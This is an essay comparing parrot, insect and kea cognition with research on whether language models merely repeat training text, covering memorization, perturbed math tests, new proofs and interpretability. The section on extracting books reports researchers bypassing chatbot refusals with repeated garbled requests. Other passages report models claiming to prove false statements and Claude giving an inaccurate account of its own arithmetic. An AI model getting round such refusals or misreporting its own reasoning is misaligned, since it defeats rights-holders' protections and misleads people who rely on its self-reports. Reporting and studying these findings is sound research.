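Alex eventually had names for more than 100 objects, seven colours and five shapes, and he used numbers up to eight. His answers were usually right. He named colours correctly 80 to 85% of the time, for instance, according to Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. He also asked for things, and he seems to have wanted what he requested about three-quarters of the time, according to Pepperberg (1987), in *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*. He would use a cork to clean his beak, for example, and if someone offered him a substitute he usually said "no" and repeated the request.

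That 1987 paper is mainly about sameness and difference, which some psychologists had thought only primates could fully understand. Pigeons can learn to pick the picture that matches a sample, but David Premack, who studied chimpanzees, argued that this was not enough to show that they understand "same". He argued that an animal that understands it should see that two things share one attribute while differing in others, and be able to use a symbol for that relation with new objects.

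Pepperberg designed a task to meet this standard. An examiner showed Alex two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to name a category: "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for matter, or material. For a red wooden triangle and a green rawhide triangle, the right answer to "What's same?" was "shape", not his word for a triangle. In training, he saw only red, green and blue objects in two shapes and two materials.

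His first answer was right in 69 of 99 trials (70%) with new pairs of fairly familiar objects. He was right in 79 of 96 (82%) when the pair included something quite unfamiliar, such as a toy car or a pink woollen pompom. Guessing among the three categories would give about 33%. Oddly, he did better with unfamiliar things. Pepperberg's explanation is that he got the objects as his reward, and a new one was more interesting to chew.

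Alex could have passed many of these trials without listening to the question. The two triangles above are alike only in shape, so a bird that always named the odd category would be right. Pepperberg therefore added trials where this strategy would fail. An examiner would show Alex a yellow and a blue triangle, both wooden, and ask "What's same?" The odd category here is colour, which is the wrong answer, and either "shape" or "mah-mah" is right. Alex's first answer was right in 49 of 55 such trials, or 89%. Guessing would score 67%, and always naming the odd category would score 0%.

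*Comprehension of "absence" by an African Grey parrot* (Pepperberg, 1988) tested Alex with pairs of objects, some identical and some with nothing in common. When the examiner asked what was different about an identical pair, the right answer was "none". Alex's accuracy was 81 to 84% with familiar objects and 73 to 78% with unfamiliar ones. He later used "none" in a way nobody had trained him to. Pepperberg had taught him to answer "What color bigger?" about two objects. The first time the objects were equal in size, he asked "What's same?" and then answered "none".

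When he was shown a mixed group of blue and red keys and toy trucks, he could also say how many blue keys there were, and he was right more than 80% of the time. Young children sometimes give the total instead. Pepperberg and Gordon (2005), in *Number comprehension by a grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus), including a zero-like concept*, showed him several groups at once, each with a different colour and number of objects, and asked, for example, which colour there were four of. He was again right more than 80% of the time, whatever the size and shape of the objects. In one session he kept answering "five" to a question about three, though no group had five objects in it. When the examiner finally asked what colour five was, he said "none".

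Alex's "none" wasn't quite zero. In a later test, an examiner lifted two cups in turn to show him what was under each, covered the objects again and asked for the total. Alex was right about 90% of the time. But when both cups were empty, he mostly refused to answer, and in three of eight trials he eventually said "one". Pepperberg agreed, in National Geographic's *Parrot Prodigy May Grasp the Concept of Zero*, that his "none" was not the same as our zero, which she said was why she called it "zero-like".

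### Was it cueing or association?

Pepperberg designed her tests to guard against cueing. In the same/different study, the examiners had never trained Alex on that task. A student who took no part in the testing chose the questions and pairs of objects and shuffled the order. Pepperberg sat in a corner with her back to the bird and repeated aloud what she heard him say. She had not seen the objects, so knowing the right answer could not influence what she heard. The examiners mixed one or two of these questions into sessions on other subjects, which made it harder for Alex to guess what kind of answer they wanted.

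These precautions did not rule out cueing, because the person who asked the question could see the objects and work out the answer, and Hans did well under the same condition. Cueing Alex would have been much harder, though. Hans only had to know when to stop, and people naturally move a little when the count they are waiting for arrives. No natural movement means "shape" rather than "material", and several examiners would have had to make the same one. Alex's large vocabulary protects the result less than it seems to, because his first answer in these trials was always one of the three category words, so a hint would have had to distinguish only three possibilities. Cueing looks unlikely, but a test in which the person facing the bird could not see the objects would have guarded against it better.

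Sceptics have also suggested that Alex had merely learned many associations. If an association links a particular sight to a particular sound through repetition, it can't explain his right answers about objects that were new to him. What he did with seven and eight is even harder to explain this way. Pepperberg spent almost a year teaching him to name the numerals 7 and 8 without showing him seven or eight of anything. He then learned that 6 is less than 7 and 7 is less than 8. When an examiner showed him groups of seven and eight objects, he gave the right number on the first trial. Nobody had paired those words with those quantities for him, so he must have inferred the quantities from the order. Children start to do this at about four, and Pepperberg wrote in 2020 that no ape had done it.

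One can stretch "association" to cover an inference like this too. Pepperberg thinks that whether everything reduces to association depends on one's theoretical framework. She points out that trained dolphins can follow new five-part instructions, and that anyone who reduces this to chains of association would have to reduce much of human language to them too. Morgan's canon helps less here than it did with Hans. Pfungst identified a specific simpler process and could switch it on and off by controlling whether the horse saw the questioner, but nobody has done anything similar for Alex.

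Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had taught signs to a chimpanzee and concluded that it had not learned language, objected more specifically that something in front of Alex always prompted the answer, whereas thinking involves information that is not in view. The addition test partly addresses this objection, since the cups hid the objects before Alex heard the question.

The main weakness of this evidence is that so much of it comes from one bird in one laboratory. Alex died in 2007, before Pepperberg could finish the addition tests. Other grey parrots have learned labels by the same method. *Abstract concept formation in African grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* describes four that learned a matching rule from only eight cards and were then tested on new ones. This supports the view that Alex was not an anomaly, but by Premack's standard, matching is a smaller achievement than naming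 the category that two objects share. Most projects of this kind have also ended, so the results are hard to repeat, and even if they are correct, we don't know how typical Alex was.

Pepperberg writes that Alex's use of symbols would not have qualified as language under any definition. But he could link words to objects and apply a few concepts correctly in new cases, and his refusal of substitutes suggests that he sometimes spoke to get something. The tests don't measure whether he consciously grasped what a word meant.

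### Reasoning that needs few words or none

The kea, a large parrot from the mountains of New Zealand, can show reasoning without using words. In 2020 Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor of the University of Auckland reported three tests of whether kea can judge probabilities. They first taught six birds that a black token earned food and an orange one did not. An experimenter then took one token from each of two transparent jars, hid one in each closed hand and let the bird choose a hand. The kea preferred the hand that had been in the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when both jars held the same number of black ones.

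In the next test, Bastos and Taylor put a barrier across the inside of each jar so that a hand could reach only the tokens above it. The kea considered only the proportion of black tokens above the barrier. In the last test, the birds watched one experimenter who consistently picked black tokens even when they were rare, and another who showed no such preference. When both then drew from jars with the same mixture, the kea tended to choose the one who had favored black. Six birds is a small sample, but a bird following a simple rule such as "go where there is more black" would not pass all three tests.

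Griffin, the parrot who had sat silently through the single-trainer sessions, played a harder version of the shell game. Hrag Pailian, Pepperberg and colleagues hid up to four coloured pompoms under cups, swapped the cups around and asked for the cup that covered a particular colour. They gave the same game to 21 children aged six to eight and 21 Harvard students. Griffin did better than the children overall. He equalled or beat the students on 12 of the 14 types of trial and fell behind them only on the most complicated ones. He had to remember where each colour was and update this as the cups moved, with nothing visible to prompt him, so the result bears directly on Terrace's criticism.

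In another experiment (Harvard Gazette, 2019), Griffin saw two pairs of cups, with a reward hidden in one cup of each pair. When a researcher showed him that one cup was empty, he chose the other cup in that pair, which had to contain a reward, over the cups in the second pair, which each had an even chance of containing one. Children aged two and a half fail this test.

Griffin knew colour names, which may have helped him even though he did the task without speaking. Pepperberg suggests that a bird with words may use them as markers to help its memory. The kea had no words to use, so their results don't have this complication.

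People once doubted such results partly because bird brains are small. Pepperberg recalls that when she started, colleagues thought it absurd to expect much from a brain the size of a shelled walnut. But brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species and found them packed far more densely in parrots and songbirds than in mammals. A blue-and-yellow macaw has slightly more neurons in its forebrain than a rhesus monkey, whose whole brain is about four times as heavy. Bird brains are also organized differently, without a layered cortex like a mammal's. Neuron counts can't show that parrots reason, which has to be tested with experiments like these, but they do remove one reason for assuming that parrots can't.

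A kea can weigh up probabilities without speaking, and a parrot may reason well while repeating phrases that mean little or nothing to it, so poor language comprehension doesn't show that an animal lacks intelligence. Fluent speech doesn't prove intelligence either, as Alex's Korean numbers show. Finding out what a speaker understands requires testing what it can do with the words.

### Pepperberg's objection to the phrase

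Pepperberg objects to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *The Other AI*, a blog post she wrote for a bird food company and calls a bit of a rant. She says the phrase wrongly treats parrots as mindless mimics. She has spent almost 50 years trying to persuade people not to use birds' names as insults, and she thinks "birdbrain" should be a compliment. Besides her own parrots, she mentions cockatoos that use tools, ravens that cooperate and scrub jays that remember past events.

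Pepperberg grants that not all parrots use speech meaningfully, and that whether they do depends on their training and how much contact they have with people. But she says untrained birds often connect particular phrases with what happens around them. Bender replies that she meant the verb "to parrot", and Pepperberg herself gives "mindlessly mimic" as one of its meanings in a review of her training method. So they may not disagree much about the word, though Pepperberg would still say that it got its meaning from a mistake about the bird.

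Pepperberg says she isn't defending AI programs, and her description of them is out of date. She writes that they store text and choose the next word by how often patterns occur in memory, which fits the old counting models much better than a modern neural network. Her objection is strongest as a correction about parrots. Some parrots understand some of their words, so comparing a language model to a parrot is not enough to show that the model understands none of its words.

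Pepperberg's training experiments also give a reason to doubt that parrots and language models learn in the same way. Alo and Kyaaro didn't even learn to say the words they heard only on tape, whereas a base model becomes fluent from text alone. Alex learned to use words through people who handed him the things he named, so a language model must have learned whatever it has learned about words in some other way.

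## Whether language models only repeat their training text

Researchers can test the claim that a language model literally parrots its training text. If the claim is true, the model should reproduce long passages of that text, fail on problems whose answers appear nowhere in it, and contain only a record of which words follow which, with nothing that represents the subject the words are about. Models do reproduce some long passages. The other two predictions have held up less well, although models still fail in ways that should worry anyone who relies on them.

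### Copying

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book (words or pieces of words, about 38 words in total) and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this at every tenth character through the book. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 87% would only just reach it. On books published after a model's training, the method found only copyright notices and well-known quotations, so chance can't explain the matches.

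Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages from the collection as a whole, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of that Harry Potter book's opening line, Llama produced a near-perfect copy of all 304 pages, with a little help at the chapter breaks. With every model they tried, the researchers recovered less than 0.4% of the text of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by one of the writers who sued Meta.

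Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four of them in August and September 2025. They typed in the opening of a book, asked the chatbot to continue it word for word, and kept asking for more. They counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter book:

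| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did they have to get round a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

To get around refusals, the researchers sent garbled versions of the request until one worked. This took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments with copyrighted books recovered at most 10% of the text.

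Language models do sometimes repeat their training text in the narrow sense, and at great length, but they don't have room to store most of it this way. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and estimated that a GPT-type model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Llama 3.1 70B could hold roughly 32 gigabytes. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is tens of thousands of gigabytes. The estimate comes from much smaller models and may be inaccurate for large ones, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

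Morris and colleagues also found that their models memorized until they reached capacity, then began to generalize and retained less of the particular texts. One would expect this if learning to add is the easiest way to predict more sums than a model can store.

### Familiar problems with the details changed

A parrot that had learned the answers to a list of sums couldn't solve them if someone changed the numbers. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models this way in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 grade-school word problems from a popular test and made 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions.

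Adding a clause that looked relevant but wasn't reduced accuracy more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating the steps of solutions in their training text without really reasoning.

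The evidence about names and numbers now looks weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. This difference accounted for about half of the remaining effects. They didn't repeat the test with irrelevant clauses.

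In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 problems in 4,473 ways, including by adding irrelevant sentences, and gave them to four models. The stronger models still did well after rewording, misspellings and changes of layout, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well with irrelevant material that led the weaker GPT-4o mini to make mistakes. All four did badly when Golsefid added instructions that conflicted with the problem or when a problem rested on an impossible premise. In the second case, they calculated an answer instead of pointing out that there wasn't one.

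These were fairly cheap models, and none was among the most capable by 2026. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones on competition problems disguised in 13 ways, with instructions for undoing each disguise. Some disguises spelled each word backwards or wrote the text along a snaking path through a grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mostly coped. Among five models with downloadable parameters, the worst lost 54% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to attempt many of the disguised problems, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether it could have solved them.

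A system that had only stored its answers would fail when a question was reworded. This describes some of the smaller models fairly well and the strongest ones badly. Calculating an answer to an impossible problem is a different fault, and schoolchildren share it. Around 1980, French researchers told children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the younger ones worked out an answer from the two numbers. They could add, but had learned that a problem in a maths lesson always has an answer.

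### Problems whose answers could not have leaked

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by having people ask the horse questions they didn't know the answers to. A similar test for a language model is to give it a problem whose solution can't be in its training text, and the simplest way to find one is to wait for a new exam.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of five models on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The models' developers had finished collecting training data before the problems were set. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six by the researchers' own grading, which gave no marks to a proof with an essential step missing. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that official graders gave a version of Nvidia's Nemotron full marks on four of the problems and one point on each of the other two.

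A group at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT runs MathArena, a platform to which it adds new problems as models get better at solving the old ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad and 74% on questions that the group drew from research papers of the previous few months. The group also asked models to prove false statements, and the models often claimed to have done so. This is the schoolchildren's mistake, made on much harder problems. A parrot is a poor analogy for a model that can solve most of these research questions, but the model's proofs still need to be checked.

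Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, takes another precaution by keeping some problems from the developers. Its FrontierMath benchmark includes Tier 4, a set of 48 extremely hard research-level problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48, with solutions, which raised an obvious worry about leaks. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 (13%) in one run and eight over two runs. Five of those eight were among the 20 problems that Epoch had held back, so access to the other 28 evidently hadn't helped much.

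By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI systems were solving problems designed so that only top human experts could solve them. Epoch thought the systems would probably soon solve some problems that no human had solved.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A correct proof of something that nobody has proved before can't be a copy of an earlier proof, but it can be hard to know that nobody has proved it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. These are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists online. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5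 had found other people's solutions in existing papers that he had missed, which was useful to him.

Bloom then helped Epoch build a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen from 652 for their interest and difficulty. To get credit, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems in the first round, solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

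There has been more progress outside those limits. By the end of October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. All the solutions came after the training data of the models Epoch had evaluated, so none of those models could have learned one in training.

A 3% success rate is low if the question is how reliably AI can do original mathematics for $300. But the two new proofs are counterexamples to the claim that language models can only repeat their training text, and human specialists had solved none of the 68 problems when the test was set up.

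OpenAI made a much larger claim on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of results and came from about 4,000 problems the company gave the model. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings.

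Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). This roughly agrees with a company representative's statement, reported in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, that about half the results were released without full verification.

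Even a proof that passes Lean needs human readers. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote in August about ten earlier results from Astra that the computer confirms the proof is valid, but a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Reading the October manuscripts may take a while. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

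For now the number 722 is weak evidence, because nobody outside the company knows how many of the results are correct and new. If even a few of the Lean-checked ones turn out to be both, they will be further counterexamples to the claim that language models only repeat their training text. They would not show that the model works without that text, because new proofs, including those by humans, mostly combine methods that mathematicians already know.

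### Tracing and altering the steps inside

A correct answer does not show how the model got it. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity, which is the set of numbers its units take on as it processes a text. They look for a pattern in this activity that occurs together with some feature of the subject, then change the pattern while the model is running and observe the effect on the output. Without making this change, they would know only that the pattern and the feature occur together, and the model might not use the pattern at all.

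A well-known early example used Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves from millions of games. The lists contained only the names of squares, with no description of the board or the rules. The network learned to predict legal moves and chose an illegal one about once in 10,000 times.

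To check whether their Othello model had memorized its training games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. When they tested this copy on those games, it still hardly ever made an illegal move.

Researchers could work out from the Othello network's internal activity which squares held which player's discs, with an error of about 2%. When they altered the activity to flip a disc, the network began to predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that can't arise in a real game and so couldn't have appeared in its training data. The network had a world model of Othello and used it to predict moves. The experiment shows that training on sequences can produce a world model, but Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, so the result doesn't show how much of the real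 world a large language model represents.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). A large model's activity is hard to read directly because each unit takes part in many unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a second network to re-describe the activity as a much larger set of "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name. The researchers could then chart how features influenced one another between a question and the answer, and test the chart by suppressing a feature or inserting a different one.

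Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had simply stored the sentence with its ending, it would not have used Texas as an intermediate step, and substituting California would not have produced California's capital.

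The researchers also had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Although the model was trained to predict one token at a time, it had learned to choose a later word in advance and write a line that led to it.

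To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other determined the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. The researchers found some of the same features active when the model processed text that wasn't written as a sum, such as a journal citation where the volume number helps to determine the year. This reuse would be unlikely if the model had only memorized sums.

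When asked how it had got 95, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People learn this method at school and describe it in the text Claude was trained on, so Claude was parroting an explanation even though it had computed the sum.

People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong in a similar way. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers mostly took the pair on the far right, then said they had chosen it for its quality. Neither a person's explanation nor a model's is a good guide to what produced the answer, so a model's description of its own reasoning, even a wrong one, is poor evidence of whether the model understands.

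The Anthropic group said its methods gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so the published examples are the successes. The second network also only approximates the model. Even so, the examples show that at least some of what Claude does is not looking up which words have followed which.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A system can predict well without having learned the law that governs what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the same general type as a language model on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict a planet's next position almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. A system that had learned Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits should have done this well, but the network did badly.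 When the researchers looked for the formula that best fitted its force predictions, they got nonsensical formulas that differed between samples of solar systems.

The same group also tested networks trained on Othello and found that they tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. This qualifies Li's result, because it suggests the networks tracked the board in about as much detail as they needed to predict the next move.

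Johannes Kepler also described the orbits accurately without Newton's law, and he still understood something about planets. But the network's skill didn't carry over to a closely related question, which is evidence against its understanding. The network was also much smaller than a commercial language model and had been trained only on orbits. Its failure is a reason not to treat good predictions as proof of understanding, but it doesn't measure what ChatGPT knows about gravity.

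In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but often failed to apply a concept they had just defined. They got about 40% of the tasks wrong when asked to write or edit an example, and scored slightly closer to chance than to perfect when asked to tell examples from non-examples. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

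Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways, which good questions reveal. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it may pass the same exam without having the ability that the exam normally indicates.

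The models in the study are old now, and newer ones would probably do better, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact rates. Alex the grey parrot could never have defined "shape", but he could apply the word to objects he had never seen. The study suggests that reciting a definition without being able to use it is more typical of a 2024 language model than of a well-trained parrot.

### Failing a system for not being human

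Comparative psychologists also recognize the opposite mistake, concluding that an animal lacks an ability because it failed a test designed around people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls one form of this "anthropofabulation", which means holding an animal or machine to a standard that people supposedly meet but mostly don't. For example, someone who says a model can't be reasoning because an irrelevant clause misled it may be comparing it with an imaginary person who is never misled by such clauses. Buckner proposes the remedy used in animal research, which is to give people the same test under the same conditions.

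Some researchers had concluded that language models were worse than people at handling sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind pointed out that the people in the comparison had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. When he gave a large model a few examples first, it did at least as well as the people had.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, also philosophers, distinguish two kinds of anthropocentric bias in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024). One is to assume that a model that fails a task must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. In June 2025, Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of several models collapsed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Critics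 replied that a full solution with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, more than the models could write within their length limits, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The models' failure to list every move was a fault of a sort, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't solve the puzzle.

The other bias is to accept that a model succeeds but dismiss the success because its method is unfamiliar. For example, someone could say that Claude isn't really adding because it doesn't use the method taught in schools.

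Without a limit, this defence could excuse almost any method. Someone could defend the orbit network by saying that it has its own alien physics and that asking for Newton's is prejudice. It is fairer to judge an unfamiliar method by how well it extends to new cases, without asking whether it works as a person does. Claude's two routes should give the right answer for pairs of numbers it has never seen, and some of the features involved are useful outside arithmetic. The orbit network's method failed when the question changed from position to force.

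### What the evidence says about each sense of understanding

Most of these experiments test whether models can apply a concept correctly in new cases. In mathematics the best models clearly can, often at a level few people reach. The errors with impossible premises, false theorems and misapplied definitions show that this ability is uneven, and that success on one task predicts success on the next less reliably for a model than for a person. Kempt and Lavie (2026) similarly argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the parrot metaphor suited early language models but that people should now drop it, because newer models work through a problem in steps, check those steps and learn from their own output. They consider this a form of reasoning, but a brittle one, because the models lack common sense and have no grounding in the world.

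Mathematics is about the least informative subject for studying grounding, because a proof about prime numbers doesn't refer to anything one could see or pick up. The Othello network linked the names of squares to a board, but the board existed only as a pattern in the moves. The Texas experiment shows that Claude correctly connects "Dallas" with "Texas" and "Austin", but it doesn't show a connection with the city itself beyond what Claude gets from the words of people who have been there.

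The couplet is somewhat relevant to whether the model has intentions. The model chose a word and then wrote towards it, so the 2021 phrase "haphazardly stitching together" is wrong for that line. Still, aiming at a rhyme is very different from wanting a reader to believe something. One would expect a speaker explaining how it did a sum to be reporting something, but Claude's explanation of its addition had little to do with what had happened inside it.

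None of these experiments measured conscious grasp, and it is hard to see how they could have.

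## Wasps and bees: how mechanical is insect behaviour?

The network trained on planetary orbits seemed to have learned gravity until researchers tested it with a slightly different question. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long used a story about a digger wasp called Sphex to make a similar point about animals, though many of the real wasps didn't behave as the story says. In the story, the wasp's behaviour looks thoughtful until someone interferes with it, and then turns out to be a fixed routine.

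### The wasp and the cricket

A female Sphex wasp digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and stores it as fresh food for her young. When she brings a cricket home, she puts it down at the entrance, goes in alone, comes out and drags it inside. She seems to be checking the burrow. But if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again, and she does this each time the cricket is moved. In the usual version of the story, someone moved a wasp's cricket forty times, and she never pulled it straight in.

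Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story this way in a 1963 book about the brain. He compared the wasp's routine to computer subroutines, and thought that human intelligence could be explained mechanically too. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, quoted the passage in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for 30 years. In his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, he used it to illustrate a fear about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

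Other writers treated it as established fact. One philosopher wrote in 2003 that an experimenter could catch out "all Sphex wasps" in this way.

### What the observers saw

Keijzer (2013) explains in *The Sphex story* that the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre did the original experiment. Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times and that she had always gone back in alone. He also tested another colony of the same species. After two or three attempts, a wasp there took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and sooner or later her neighbours did the same. Wasps at a third site went back in alone every time. Fabre, who believed that God had created each species with its instincts, decided that the clever colony was the exception.

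Later observers repeated the test, some of them with wasps that hunt grasshoppers or caterpillars:

| Observer | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, about 1900 | One American Sphex, on three days | Took the prey straight in after four, four and seven repeats |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then took it in |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
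| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden diggers (a Sphex species) | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Wooldridge probably took the story from *The Science of Life*, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. Immediately after describing the forty repeats, the book says that the Peckhams' wasp eventually dragged her prey in. Wooldridge omitted this, and he also omitted Fabre's name, so his readers, most of whom knew little about insects, would have had trouble checking the story.

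The repetition may also serve a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round in the burrow so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. These wasps had to learn a new way of turning before they could skip the visit. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly useful, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily get stuck. One of Teschner's wasps, number 91, nested on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough as she turned round. The seventh time, she seized it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

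Keijzer suggests that the anecdote lasted because both sides of an old argument about the mind could use it. People who think the mind is separate from matter could cite the wasp to show that insects have only instinct, while those who think the mind is a mechanism could cite it to show that a mechanism can look like a mind.

Dennett's worry about free will doesn't depend on real wasps, since an imaginary robot would illustrate it just as well. But the story doesn't show that insects in general run through fixed programs. Twelve of Brockmann's wasps did go through the routine fifteen times, so a routine can look purposeful until someone disturbs it. Disturbing it is a good way to find out how flexible it is. Researchers test language models the same way when they change the details of a maths problem. In both cases, they need to report how many passed as well as the most striking failure.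 A screenshot of a chatbot's absurd mistake can mislead people, just as the forty repeats did, if nobody asks how often the mistake happens.

### Can honeybees count?

Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, trained honeybees on cards showing between one and six shapes. Some bees had to choose the card with more shapes and others the card with fewer. When the choice was between five shapes and two or three, bees trained to choose more were right about 75% of the time and those trained to choose fewer about 68%, according to Inverse. When the researchers then introduced a blank card, bees trained to choose fewer shapes tended to treat it as less than one, according to Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals*. Howard and colleagues compared this understanding of zero with that of grey parrots and preschool children.

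A card with more shapes usually also has a greater total length of edge, shapes spread over a larger area, and more frequent changes between light and dark. A blank card has the lowest value on all three measures, so a bee that had learned to prefer plainer cards would choose it without any idea of zero.

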